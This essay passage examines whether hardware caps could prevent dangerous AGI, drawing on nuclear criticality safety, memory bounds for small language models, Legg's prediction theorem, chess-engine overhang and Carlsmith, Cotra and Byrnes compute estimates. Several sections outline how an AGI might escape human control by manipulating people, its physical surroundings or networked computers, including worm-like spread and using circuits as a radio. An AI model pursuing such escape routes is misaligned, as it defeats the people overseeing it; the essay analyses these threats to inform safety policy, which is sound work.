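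The standard diameter limit for a long cylinder of uranium-235 solution is 13.9 cm, so the bottles were narrow enough to be safe, but the tank was more than three times as wide as the limit. American and British processing plants had seven accidents of this kind between 1958 and 1970. The causes were faulty equipment, poor procedures, and people not following the procedures. Investigators did not attribute any of the accidents to wrong or misread criticality data.

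To protect against such failures, the criticality standard recommends that a process require at least two unlikely, independent and simultaneous changes before an accident is possible. It also recommends that, where practicable, a plant rely on the dimensions of its equipment rather than on rules for its workers. The uranium at Wood River Junction was safe in its bottle but not in the tank. Cogliati's small computers might similarly be safe alone but become dangerous when networked.

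A good safety record can also mislead people. Five of the seven accidents happened between 1958 and 1962, when plants were processing more material than their designers had planned for. A long period without accidents had made it hard to justify spending money on better controls. This is a reason to be cautious about arguing that a level of AI hardware is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far.

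### What AI lacks

AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of k. Cogliati's function AGIT comes closest in purpose, but it is only true or false, so it would not show a project approaching the threshold. A more useful quantity would have a known value at which takeoff begins, and researchers could measure it while an AI was still safe. The returns parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is one possible counterpart to k because progress on fixed hardware accelerates when r is above 1. A 2026 paper on recursive criticality also applies the idea of a critical threshold to self-improving AI.

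Finding such a quantity is mainly a job for theory, and even a crude theory would be very useful. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to further improvements k times as large. As long as k stayed below 1, the total effect would be 1/(1 − k) times the original improvement, and researchers could watch this multiplier grow, as physicists did with Fermi's pile. It would be hard to separate the AI's contribution from the effects of human research and new chips. Researchers would also need evidence that k stays roughly constant from one improvement to the next. In a nuclear system, k is a property of the material, but an AI that has just improved itself is a different system and may have a different k.

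AI also lacks benchmark experiments near the threshold. Criticality specialists can draw on many systems that reached k = 1 and then stopped safely. All experience with AI comes from below the threshold, if there is one, and nobody knows how far below. An engineer who extrapolated by more than 10% would be told to find more experiments, whereas the training limits that MIRI and Aguirre propose differ by a factor of a thousand. Theory alone cannot replace these experiments. Early in the nuclear programme, physicists knew in principle how to calculate a critical mass, but lacked good enough data and methods to do it accurately.

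In *Thoughts on hardware limits to prevent AGI*, Cogliati acknowledges that making an AGI and watching it take off would be a dangerous experiment, and he suggests some safer ones. Researchers could find the least memory and speed a program needs to play chess or Go at expert level. They could also study cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In one such grid, a pattern of 94,794 cells can run any program and build a copy of itself. Cogliati would like to know how much computing a program needs to design such a pattern for a grid whose rules are new to it.

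These experiments could show how the hardware needed for a difficult task changes as algorithms improve. The second also tests whether a program can cope with an unfamiliar world, which seems relevant to an AI escaping human control. But neither involves an AI that improves itself. They are like nuclear experiments with a different material, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants validation experiments to contain the same fissionable element as the system they are used to validate. Cogliati thinks experiments can provide only limited information without a working theory.

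Uranium also has an advantage over AI because its properties stay the same. The limits do change as people measure those properties better. *Subcritical limits for Uranium-235 systems* (1982) recalculated the limits in the American standard and proposed stricter values where there were doubts, and Greene (2025), in *Comparison Calculations of Subcritical Limits in ANSI/ANS-8.1*, describes another review prompted by new data and programs. But 350 grams of uranium-235 is no more dangerous now than it was in 1942. For chips, a margin of 2.3 would last about nine months if computing needs fell threefold each year, the rate MIRI cites.

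Theory might show how far algorithms can improve. A proof that some necessary part of a takeoff requires at least a certain amount of memory or computing would hold for future algorithms too. If such a proof is out of reach, a government could at least use a reliable forecast of algorithmic progress to work out how large a margin it needs for the next few years.

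## What can be shown about computers that are too small

In *Thoughts on hardware limits to prevent AGI*, Cogliati sketched an argument that an AGI on a Commodore 64 could not escape human control. He listed three ways it could escape: by manipulating people, the physical environment, or other computers. Manipulating people probably takes some fluency in language, and manipulating the environment takes some knowledge of it and some ability to simulate it. He argued that neither fluent language nor a complicated simulation fits in the machine's 64 KiB of memory.

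This argument leaves out other computers. Malicious programs have spread between computers for decades without using language or simulations, and some are tiny. The Slammer worm, which infected tens of thousands of servers within minutes in 2003, was 376 bytes long. A person had found the weakness it exploited, and a program on a Commodore 64 might not be able to find one. Still, the argument only works for a computer with no network connection. Cogliati therefore wrote about non-networked machines, and suggested Faraday cages (metal enclosures that block radio signals) in case a program used the computer's circuits as a radio.

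By 2025 Cogliati thought that 64 KiB of total storage was definitely too little for an AGI to gain independence, and that 2 MiB was very likely too little. His paper *Memory and FLOPS Hardware Limits to Prevent AGI* gives the calculations. The limits cover disks, main memory and the processor's registers. He considers write-once media, such as paper tape and CD-Rs, safer than rewritable media of the same size, because a program can fill them only once, which makes them poor working memory.

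### Fluent language

Cogliati takes 20,000 words as a typical human vocabulary. He cites a plain list of 10,000 English words that takes up 75,880 bytes, which is more than the Commodore 64's total of 65,536. A list of 20,000 words would need about 150,000 bytes, and definitions would need more. Language programs also often store each word as a vector, a list of at least 100 numbers that represents how people use the word. At one byte per number, vectors for 1,000 words would take 100,000 bytes. A computer with 512 KiB could hold vectors for only about 5,000 words, and Cogliati thinks it should be possible to prove that a computer of that size cannot use language fluently either.

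These figures are suggestive but not a proof. Cogliati says that the vocabulary would not fit "without compression", and the 20,000-word list would only have to shrink by a factor of 2.3. That seems feasible, since neighbouring words in an alphabetical list share most of their first letters. A program might also manipulate someone with far fewer words.

His historical example is SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that could discuss a simulated world of toy blocks. He counted fewer than 500 words in its dictionary and wrote that it would fit in 512 KiB. By his own figures, it used 100K to 140K 36-bit memory words, or 450 to 630 KiB, so it would fit only at the low end of that range. The size of one old program is also weak evidence about how small a better one could be.

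Modern language models provide a better test. Their size is usually given in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The memory a model needs depends on how precisely a developer stores each parameter.

| Parameters | 4 bytes each | 1 byte each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 98 KiB | 24 KiB | 12 KiB |
| 1 million | 3.8 MiB | 977 KiB | 488 KiB |
| 10 million | 38 MiB | 9.5 MiB | 4.8 MiB |

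In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained small models on simple stories that larger models had written in words a three- or four-year-old would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters could then write several paragraphs of coherent, almost perfectly grammatical English. Ten million parameters at one byte each need slightly more memory than a Cray-1 had, but at four bits each they would fit easily. So some kind of fluency is possible with roughly 75 to 150 times the memory of a Commodore 64, and perhaps with less.

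These models contain very little information about the world beyond children's stories, and writing a story is much easier than persuading a suspicious adult. But the experiment separates fluency from knowledge, and good grammar seems to take up much less room in a model than the many facts needed to discuss everything.

Somebody has also run a transformer on an actual Commodore 64. *Soul Player C64* (adunk, 2026), a forum post, links to the project, whose description warns that the model will produce broken sentences. One commenter found its sample output nonsensical. According to a news summary, *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*, the model has two layers and takes about 60 seconds to generate each token, a word or piece of a word. A paragraph of 100 tokens would therefore take about an hour and 40 minutes. The evidence is thin, but it agrees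 with Cogliati's view that the machine can run the architecture and is limited by the number of parameters that fit.

### How much a small model can know

Researchers have measured how much information a model can store in each parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts and found that they could store about 2 bits per parameter, even when each parameter took up only one byte of memory. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter using random strings of bits, which a model can only memorize because they have no pattern to learn.

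At one byte per parameter, 64 KiB holds 65,536 parameters, which could store 16 KiB of facts at 2 bits per parameter. At two bytes per parameter and 3.6 bits of information each, the total is about 14 KiB. A Commodore 64 filled entirely with a language model could therefore store about as much information as a few thousand words of plain text, or somewhat more words if the text was compressed.

These are measurements of current models and training methods, and someone could invent a more efficient way to store knowledge. But no algorithm can store more than 524,288 bits of information in 64 KiB of memory. If someone showed that a dangerous AI needs at least a billion bits of knowledge, we would know that any computer with less than about 119 MiB of storage was safe on its own.

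Nobody has shown anything like this. Byrnes's doubt that an AGI could fit its knowledge into 16 MB is an argument of the same type, but it relies on a judgement about what an AGI has to know. An AGI would also need to store less knowledge if it could look things up on the internet.

### Simulating the physical world

Cogliati's second example is a molecular simulation of a 10 × 10 × 10 cube. Each point in the cube has three vectors, which could be its position, velocity and acceleration. Each vector has three numbers of four bytes. The program keeps one copy of everything for the beginning of a step and another for the end:

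10³ × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 72,000 bytes

This exceeds the Commodore 64's memory by only about 10%. A 9 × 9 × 9 cube would need 52,488 bytes and would fit. The original cube would also fit if the program used two-byte numbers, which would halve the total to 36,000 bytes.

The bigger problem is that the same test would make almost every computer look safe. With 1,000 TiB, the supercomputer that Cogliati considers almost certainly dangerous could hold a cube with about 24,800 points on each side. If the points are atoms a quarter of a nanometre apart, the cube is about 6 micrometres wide, smaller than a grain of sand. An AI that had to simulate its surroundings atom by atom could not escape from that machine either.

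People and animals manipulate their environment with much rougher models. A burglar can open a window without simulating its molecules. Cogliati recognises this and says the real question is whether a model's approximations are too crude to be useful. More memory allows better approximations, so he expects the chance of escape to rise with memory. He very much doubts that a program could simulate enough of reality in 4 KiB, and thinks it highly likely that one could in 1,000 TiB. He also says there is nothing special about 64 KiB. Setting a limit between those two sizes would require working out how accurate a model an escape needs, which depends on the surroundings as much as on the computer.

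### Legg's theorem

Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, but his proof is about machines with unlimited memory. Cogliati points out that people can prove things about machines with finite memory that they cannot prove about Turing's. In principle, they could check every state the machine can be in. But 64 KiB of memory has 2^524,288 possible states, a number with about 158,000 digits, so a practical proof needs a general argument about what small programs cannot do.

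Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave an argument of this type in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considered programs that predict an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

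Legg proved that a predictor p that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself be about that complex:

K(p) > n − c

K(p) is the predictor's complexity, and c is a constant that depends on the type of computer but not on n.

For any predictor, we can write a program that runs it and always outputs the digit it did not predict, so the predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong. The program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and only a complex predictor can learn all sequences up to a high complexity. Legg also showed that a predictor need not be much longer than n bits to learn all sequences of complexity up to n.

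The theorem matters for AI because an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions. Legg notes that his results also apply to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The results set a minimum on the memory a computer needs, because it has to store a program to run it. If we ignore the constant, a Commodore 64 cannot hold a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 600,000 bits.

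Nobody knows what value of n would make an AI dangerous, and an AI does not have to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. Some very complex sequences are easy to predict. For example, a program that always predicts zero will learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros.

Another of Legg's results makes it even harder to get a useful number. He describes a single short predictor that can learn any sequence generated by a program that reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n, which is a very generous time limit. After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, picks the first one in a fixed order whose output matches the digits so far, and predicts that program's next digit. The only sequences that require a long predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, and an AI trying to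 escape would have little reason to predict them.

This short predictor would be useless in practice. After 100 digits, it could need up to about 6 × 10^60 steps to make its next prediction. Cogliati's 60-petaFLOP/s supercomputer would take more than 10^36 years to perform that many, even at one step per FLOP. Legg also assumes unlimited storage, so a short program can still need enormous working memory. A useful theorem would have to limit both time and memory, and probably also the amount of data the AI can learn from. Legg suggested restricting both the predictors and the sequences, and considering how quickly a predictor learns, but warned that this would be much harder to analyse.

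He also proved that above some value of n, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular program learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to n, although such powerful predictors exist. He estimated this value at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and computer. A hardware limit would need a proof that a small computer is too weak to be dangerous, and this result does not rule out such a proof.

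A proof that a computer is too small for any AGI would be especially valuable if Cogliati is right that an ethical AGI probably needs more hardware than an unethical one. He argues in *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* that an ethical AGI could be made smaller by deleting the parts that work out whether its actions would harm others. A hardware limit between the two minimums would then allow only unethical AGIs, so lowering a limit into this gap could make the world less safe. A commenter objected that an AGI drawn at random would almost never be ethical, in which case the gap makes little difference. If either is right, a limit has to be below the smallest possible AGI to be reliably safe.

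### Chess on old computers

With no such theorem, we can look at how little hardware people have needed for difficult tasks. Cogliati proposed testing this with expert-level chess or Go. The 2020 AI Alignment Forum post *measuring hardware overhang* had already done much of the work for chess by examining how well a modern chess program would play on 1990s computers. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but the algorithms are not yet good enough.

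In one experiment, the chess program Stockfish 8 played 10,000 matches against older programs and slower versions of itself, which could search fewer positions. The number of positions was converted, using benchmarks, into MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and then into the year when an ordinary computer reached that speed. Playing strength is measured in Elo points, which players gain by winning and lose by losing.

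| Program | Machine | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1997 supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips | Beat world champion Garry Kasparov, rated about 2,850 |
| Stockfish 8 | 1994 desktop with a 100 MHz Intel 486 (simulated) | About 2,850 |
| Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network | 200 MHz Pentium | About 3,000 |
| Stockfish 8 | About half the computing power of that Pentium | About 3,000 |
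| Stockfish 8 | 2019 desktop | About 3,400 |

Stockfish needed only 68 MIPS to match Kasparov, and a 486 runs at about 70, so a desktop computer sold three years before Deep Blue's victory could have played as well as the world champion with the right program. The estimated overhang is 2 to 3 orders of magnitude in computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

The experiment tested only the effect of speed. Stockfish had 1 GB of memory throughout, which almost no 486 had. A real 486 would probably also do somewhat worse than the simulation. In benchmarks the author cites, a 150 MHz Pentium searches about 20 positions per million instructions, compared with about 47 for a modern processor. He considered such corrections small next to an overhang of several orders of magnitude.

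The Top Chess Engine Championship has a side event for programs of at most 4,096 bytes. Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k* reports that two entrants had ratings above 3,000, and Chessdom's *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine* gives the winner's rating as 3,041. The limit applies to the program file, not to the memory the program uses while running, so this is evidence that a very short program can play chess very well on a fast modern computer. This fits Cogliati's warning that checking the length of an unknown program would not offer much protection.

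In late 2024, the chess federation FIDE and Google announced a contest that came closer to the experiment he had in mind, because it limited both computing power and memory. In a forum thread about it, *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (2024), one user gave the memory limit as 5 MB and recalled that many old dedicated chess computers had only 1 KB.

### What chess implies for general ability

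The chess results weaken the argument that a machine is safe because nobody has made an AGI on it. In 1997, desktop computers were already powerful enough to beat the world champion, although experience suggested that it took a supercomputer. The Cray-1's long record without an AGI might be misleading in the same way.

Cogliati has a second reason to think that a Cray-1 is safe. A fruit fly's brain has about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which he considers comparable to a Cray-1 in memory and in some sense superior in computing power. Evolution has not produced general intelligence in a brain of that size, despite searching for far longer than fifty years. However, natural selection favored flies that were good at surviving and reproducing as flies, so there may have been little selection pressure toward general intelligence.

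A 486's performance at chess does not show that it can do everything a human expert can. Chess has a few fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. A program can simulate the consequences of a move perfectly and needs no knowledge of anything outside the game. An AI trying to manipulate people knows its environment only partly and cannot simulate it exactly.

Tasks that are similarly hard for people can differ enormously in the hardware they need. A commenter on *measuring hardware overhang* pointed out that arithmetic used to be a skilled job, yet a computer needs vastly less power for superhuman arithmetic than for superhuman chess. This example weakens an argument that the commenter also considered. Evolution did not prepare the human brain for chess, programming or aircraft design, so perhaps the brain is about equally inefficient at all of them. If so, a computer should need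 about as much power to match the best engineers as to match the best chess players.

Arithmetic also provides an example of a proper lower bound. To add two numbers, a circuit must use every input digit, because changing any one of them changes the answer. It therefore needs at least one logic gate per digit, and known circuits need only a few per digit. Nobody has a comparable result for chess. The post's guess that future programs would gain less than three orders of magnitude on a 486 is a judgement from experience, based on the view that there is a limit to what a very slow machine can do.

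Experiments of this type can only move the estimated minimum down. If a program plays expert chess on a small machine, we know the machine is big enough, but if every program fails, somebody might still write a better one. If researchers keep trying and the minimum stops falling, that is some evidence that they are close to the real limit. But it would apply to only one task, and a government could not safely raise its hardware limit because of it.

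### Patterns that build copies of themselves

Cogliati's other proposed experiment starts from John von Neumann's question in the 1940s about how complicated a machine has to be to reproduce itself. The mathematician answered it by designing a pattern in a cellular automaton whose cells each had 29 possible states. Edgar Codd found a simpler system with eight states in 1968, but his self-reproducing computer would have needed about 283 million cells. In 1973, John Devore adjusted the rules and reduced the number to the 94,794 cells that Cogliati cites, about 3,000 times fewer.

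A cell with eight possible states takes three bits to store, so Devore's pattern needs about 35 KiB. One copy fits in a Commodore 64, but two do not unless the program compresses them. A pattern that can run any program and copy itself therefore doesn't need much memory. A pattern that only copies itself needs even less. In a related system, Christopher Langton made loops of only 86 cells that copy themselves but cannot run arbitrary programs.

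Time can be a greater obstacle than memory. The first complete version of von Neumann's machine, from 1995, needs 63 billion steps to make one copy, which would take two years at 1,000 steps per second. Its designers had not seen it reproduce when they published it. Since 2008, a better simulation algorithm has allowed a desktop computer to make the copy in minutes, though it uses a lot of memory.

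Cogliati thinks the small size of these patterns does not prove much, and is more interested in the task of designing one for an unfamiliar grid. People needed decades to get from von Neumann's idea to a complete working pattern, so designing a pattern is much harder than running it. A proposed design is also easy to test, because a separate, larger computer can run it and check whether a working copy appears. The result would not depend on anyone's opinion of how intelligent the program is.

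## Estimates of how much hardware would be enough

Experiments on small computers don't show how large a computer must be to be dangerous. Most estimates are based on the human brain, because it is the only working example of general intelligence. Some estimate how fast a computer must be to run a program as capable as a brain, which matters for a cap on the speed of machines. Others estimate how many operations it would take to create such a program, which matters for a cap on the operations used in training.

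### The speed of a brain

Cogliati's figure for the brain comes from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who multiplied the number of connections between neurons by the number of calculations he thought each one performs per second:

100 trillion × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

If a calculation counts as one FLOP, this is 20 petaFLOP/s. Kurzweil remarked that the figure might be too high. In *Thoughts on hardware limits to prevent AGI*, Cogliati called it "a bit of a conjecture" until somebody emulates a brain, and tripled it to get the speed of his 60-petaFLOP/s supercomputer. He reasoned that a computer with spare speed could run more efficient algorithms than the brain, which cannot quickly rewire itself to apply more neurons to a problem.

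*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarises a more careful investigation for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He most trusted the "mechanistic" method, which estimates the computing power needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells send each other.

A neuron signals by firing a spike, an electrical pulse that travels to its synapses, the connections with other neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a neuron typically fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. So between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real effect is more complicated:

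Low end: 10^13 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

High end: 10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The computer also has to work out when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks learning plausibly fits within this range too, though he is less sure. Brain cells also communicate in other ways, such as slower chemical signals, but he doubts these would add much to the total.

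The firing rate explains much of the difference from Kurzweil's estimate. At one FLOP per spike and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, his 100 trillion connections would need only 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, 200 to 2,000 times less than he calculated.

| Carlsmith's method | Evidence | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
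| Functional | Retina, using neural networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Visual cortex, compared with an image classifier | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | The brain's 20-watt power supply | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Traffic between neurons, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The functional method takes the computation needed to roughly match one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. For example, one image classifier needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times more computation, and that the task uses 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. He calls these assumptions "very made-up". They imply that the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The two estimates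 based on the retina differ by up to eight orders of magnitude, which shows how fragile the method is.

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This is not a strict ceiling on what the brain does, because the brain may not compute with anything like ordinary FLOP, and in theory a machine can do very complex computations while erasing few bits.

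Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. His central figure is about the speed of one H100 and a sixtieth of the 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s that Cogliati calls almost certainly dangerous. But Carlsmith's range for the mechanistic method extends to 10^17 FLOP/s, so Kurzweil's estimate alone cannot justify calling Cogliati's figure "almost certainly" dangerous.

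### Enough is not the same as necessary

Carlsmith compares his project to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. If you count 100,000 bricks in the old bridge, you know that 100,000 are enough. But you don't know how many fewer would also be enough, because you have studied one example and not the theory of bridge-building.

Even a perfect measurement of the brain would only give an upper limit on the minimum hardware needed to run an AGI. Evolution had constraints that engineers don't. A brain has to fit in a skull, grow from a small genome and run on food, and evolution could never redesign it from scratch.

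The threshold could also be higher than the brain estimate with known algorithms, because they may not use hardware as well as a brain would. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that the Fugaku supercomputer already performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, well above the figures he found most plausible for the brain, but he warned that the software might be extremely difficult to create.

### The computing needed to create one

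Training a system means running it many times. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games in training. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used his brain estimates to work out how much training a powerful AI might need.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method, as Epoch AI explains, treats compute as a key bottleneck. She based her estimates on several biological quantities, or anchors, and gave each a probability of being the right guide. The figures are her medians, assuming 2020 algorithms.

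| Anchor | Assumption about training | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Like a child growing up, but less efficient | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | About as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
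| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all our ancestors' nervous systems did | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all the anchors are far too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain doing 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds (about 32 years), which is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median is much higher because she expected machine learning to be less efficient than a child's learning. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that their nervous systems averaged roughly 10^4 FLOP/s, about as much as a tiny worm's. Over about a billion years, that comes to roughly 10^41 FLOP.

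The three neural network anchors differ in their horizon, which is how long the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that learns to run a company might not get it for years, so each lesson takes far more computation. Depending on the horizon, the estimate ranges from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. If theorists could show which horizon a dangerous AI needs, that would reduce the uncertainty more than better measurements of the brain would.

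The medians span 13 orders of magnitude from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor, slightly more than Cogliati's margin. The span is 17 if we start from the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP. This is a fairly direct measure of how little anyone knew, although Cotra put 60% of her weight on the anchors between 10^31 and 3 × 10^34 FLOP, a range of only about 3.5 orders of magnitude.

### Criticisms of the anchors

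Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method. But in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended it as a way to find bounds. The evolution anchor looks like a natural upper bound, since evolution produced human intelligence by blind search.

But critics have pointed out that Cotra counted only the computing in the animals' nervous systems. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, which could take far more computing. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reviews such criticisms and uses thermodynamics to estimate an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP. This is a fifth of Cotra's figure, a small change on a scale of 13 orders of magnitude.

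Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, arguing that the resources biology uses to produce intelligence are poor evidence about what an AI needs, because the AI would use them in a completely different way. This is the more worrying criticism for a hardware limit because, if he is right, the hardware needed could be far below every anchor.

Cotra also underestimated the rate of progress. She assumed that the computing needed would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. MIRI cites a threefold yearly fall, which halves it in less than eight months. Between 2020 and 2026, a two-year halving time would have cut the medium-horizon figure by a factor of 8, and a threefold yearly fall by a factor of about 700.

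Cotra's original median date for affordable transformative AI was 2052. In 2022 she moved her personal median to around 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI that could automate AI research would be enough, and partly because short-horizon training seemed more plausible to her. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits her with predicting the AI boom and recognising how much scale would matter. However, a forecast can get the trend right and still misjudge the final threshold by many orders of magnitude.

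### The case for one gaming PC

Byrnes thinks a much smaller machine would be enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method but assumes 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second and only 1 FLOP per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He argues that even this is too high, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm would not need to simulate neurons. Similarly, a laptop could multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, but it is much faster to multiply them directly on the laptop's processor.

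Byrnes draws an analogy to video game emulators. A programmer who wanted a perfect emulator of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that generally ran at about 3 MHz, struggled to get it to run in real time on a 3 GHz PC. Less faithful emulators had played the same games on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes thinks he could similarly cut the brain estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, though he doesn't justify that number. He therefore considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on the compute needed, which is slightly more than the roughly 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s of an RTX 4090.

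The second part of his argument is about memory. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, and that this could be compressed into about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 GB. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 GB. The graphics card can read 10 GB from its memory 100 times a second, which he thinks is enough for thinking at human speed.

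The memory estimate has held up less well. In 2024 Byrnes raised his upper bound on memory to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who had supposedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of onboard memory, so an AGI that needed 100 GB would have to keep most of its knowledge in slower memory. Byrnes still stood by his 75% estimate. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computing, thought training an AGI would take closer to 1,000 of these cards, because of memory rather than speed. In January 2023, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for running a human-level AGI five years after its first demonstration, about 3,000 times Byrnes's bound on computing speed.

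Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, extended the claim from running an AGI to training one. He believes that large language models will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually find a different kind of algorithm, more like the brain's, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His main evidence is that the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its whole surface, and that its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also describes the rest of the body. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet this one design let humans invent farming, science and rockets, which our ancestors had not needed on the savannah.

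Byrnes expects such an AI to need a thousand times less training compute than developers used for language models in 2022. He cites an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, so the new algorithm would need about 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s at full speed could do that in a little over three weeks:

2 × 10^22 ÷ (10 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 23 days

This would defeat most proposed limits. The training run would be 50 times smaller than the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban, and a cluster of ten H100s would be too small to require registration. Byrnes concludes that tens of thousands of people and groups could train a superintelligence once the method became known, and he is pessimistic about regulating AGI through large data centres.

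He also expects very little warning. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text, but he thinks a brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games, and would look unimpressive until it was nearly finished. He expects getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence to take at most 30 person-years of research and no more than about two years. The takeoff he predicts doesn't depend on the AI improving itself, because a human-level program would become far more powerful if somebody gave it more neurons, ran it faster or made many copies.

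Yudkowsky goes much further, suggesting that human ingenuity might eventually fit an AGI on a home computer from 1995. Cogliati thinks this could mean a 90 MHz Pentium, which is slower than the Cray-1 that he considers probably safe. Yudkowsky's claim makes sense only if the brain is a very wasteful computer. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell disputes this premise and calls Yudkowsky's model "substantially incorrect". Byrnes does not need the premise, because his savings in computation come mostly from running the brain's algorithm on silicon without simulating the cells. He doubts that AGI will use a dramatically better algorithm.

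### Replies from people who expect large machines first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply to Byrnes in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He accepts that a more powerful kind of AI might exist, but expects weak and inefficient versions of it to come first. He thinks somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

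He thinks a simple core does not guarantee quick progress. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but researchers still needed years to get from the basic idea to today's models. He also thinks developers would combine a brain-like algorithm with language models, or train it to imitate people, to get something useful sooner, which would spread the progress out.

Greenblatt also used Go to estimate how much more compute it takes to get from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman level. In AlphaGo Zero's training, ten times more compute improved play by perhaps two to four standard deviations of human skill. Going from two standard deviations above the median player to 7.5 would therefore take about 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, he expects an improvement of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute around the level of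 top humans. At that rate, the same 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times more compute.

Another commenter argued that evolution improves a design only through small steps that are each useful, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful innovations, and copying only some of them should produce a partly working AI. A third replied that if you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece, even though engineers developed it in stages.

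Byrnes replies to the objections that partial versions will exist, but nobody will notice them because they won't do anything that language models can't already do. He also thinks that training a brain-like AI to imitate people would hold it back. Someone who doesn't understand a remark learns more by asking what it means than by repeating it.

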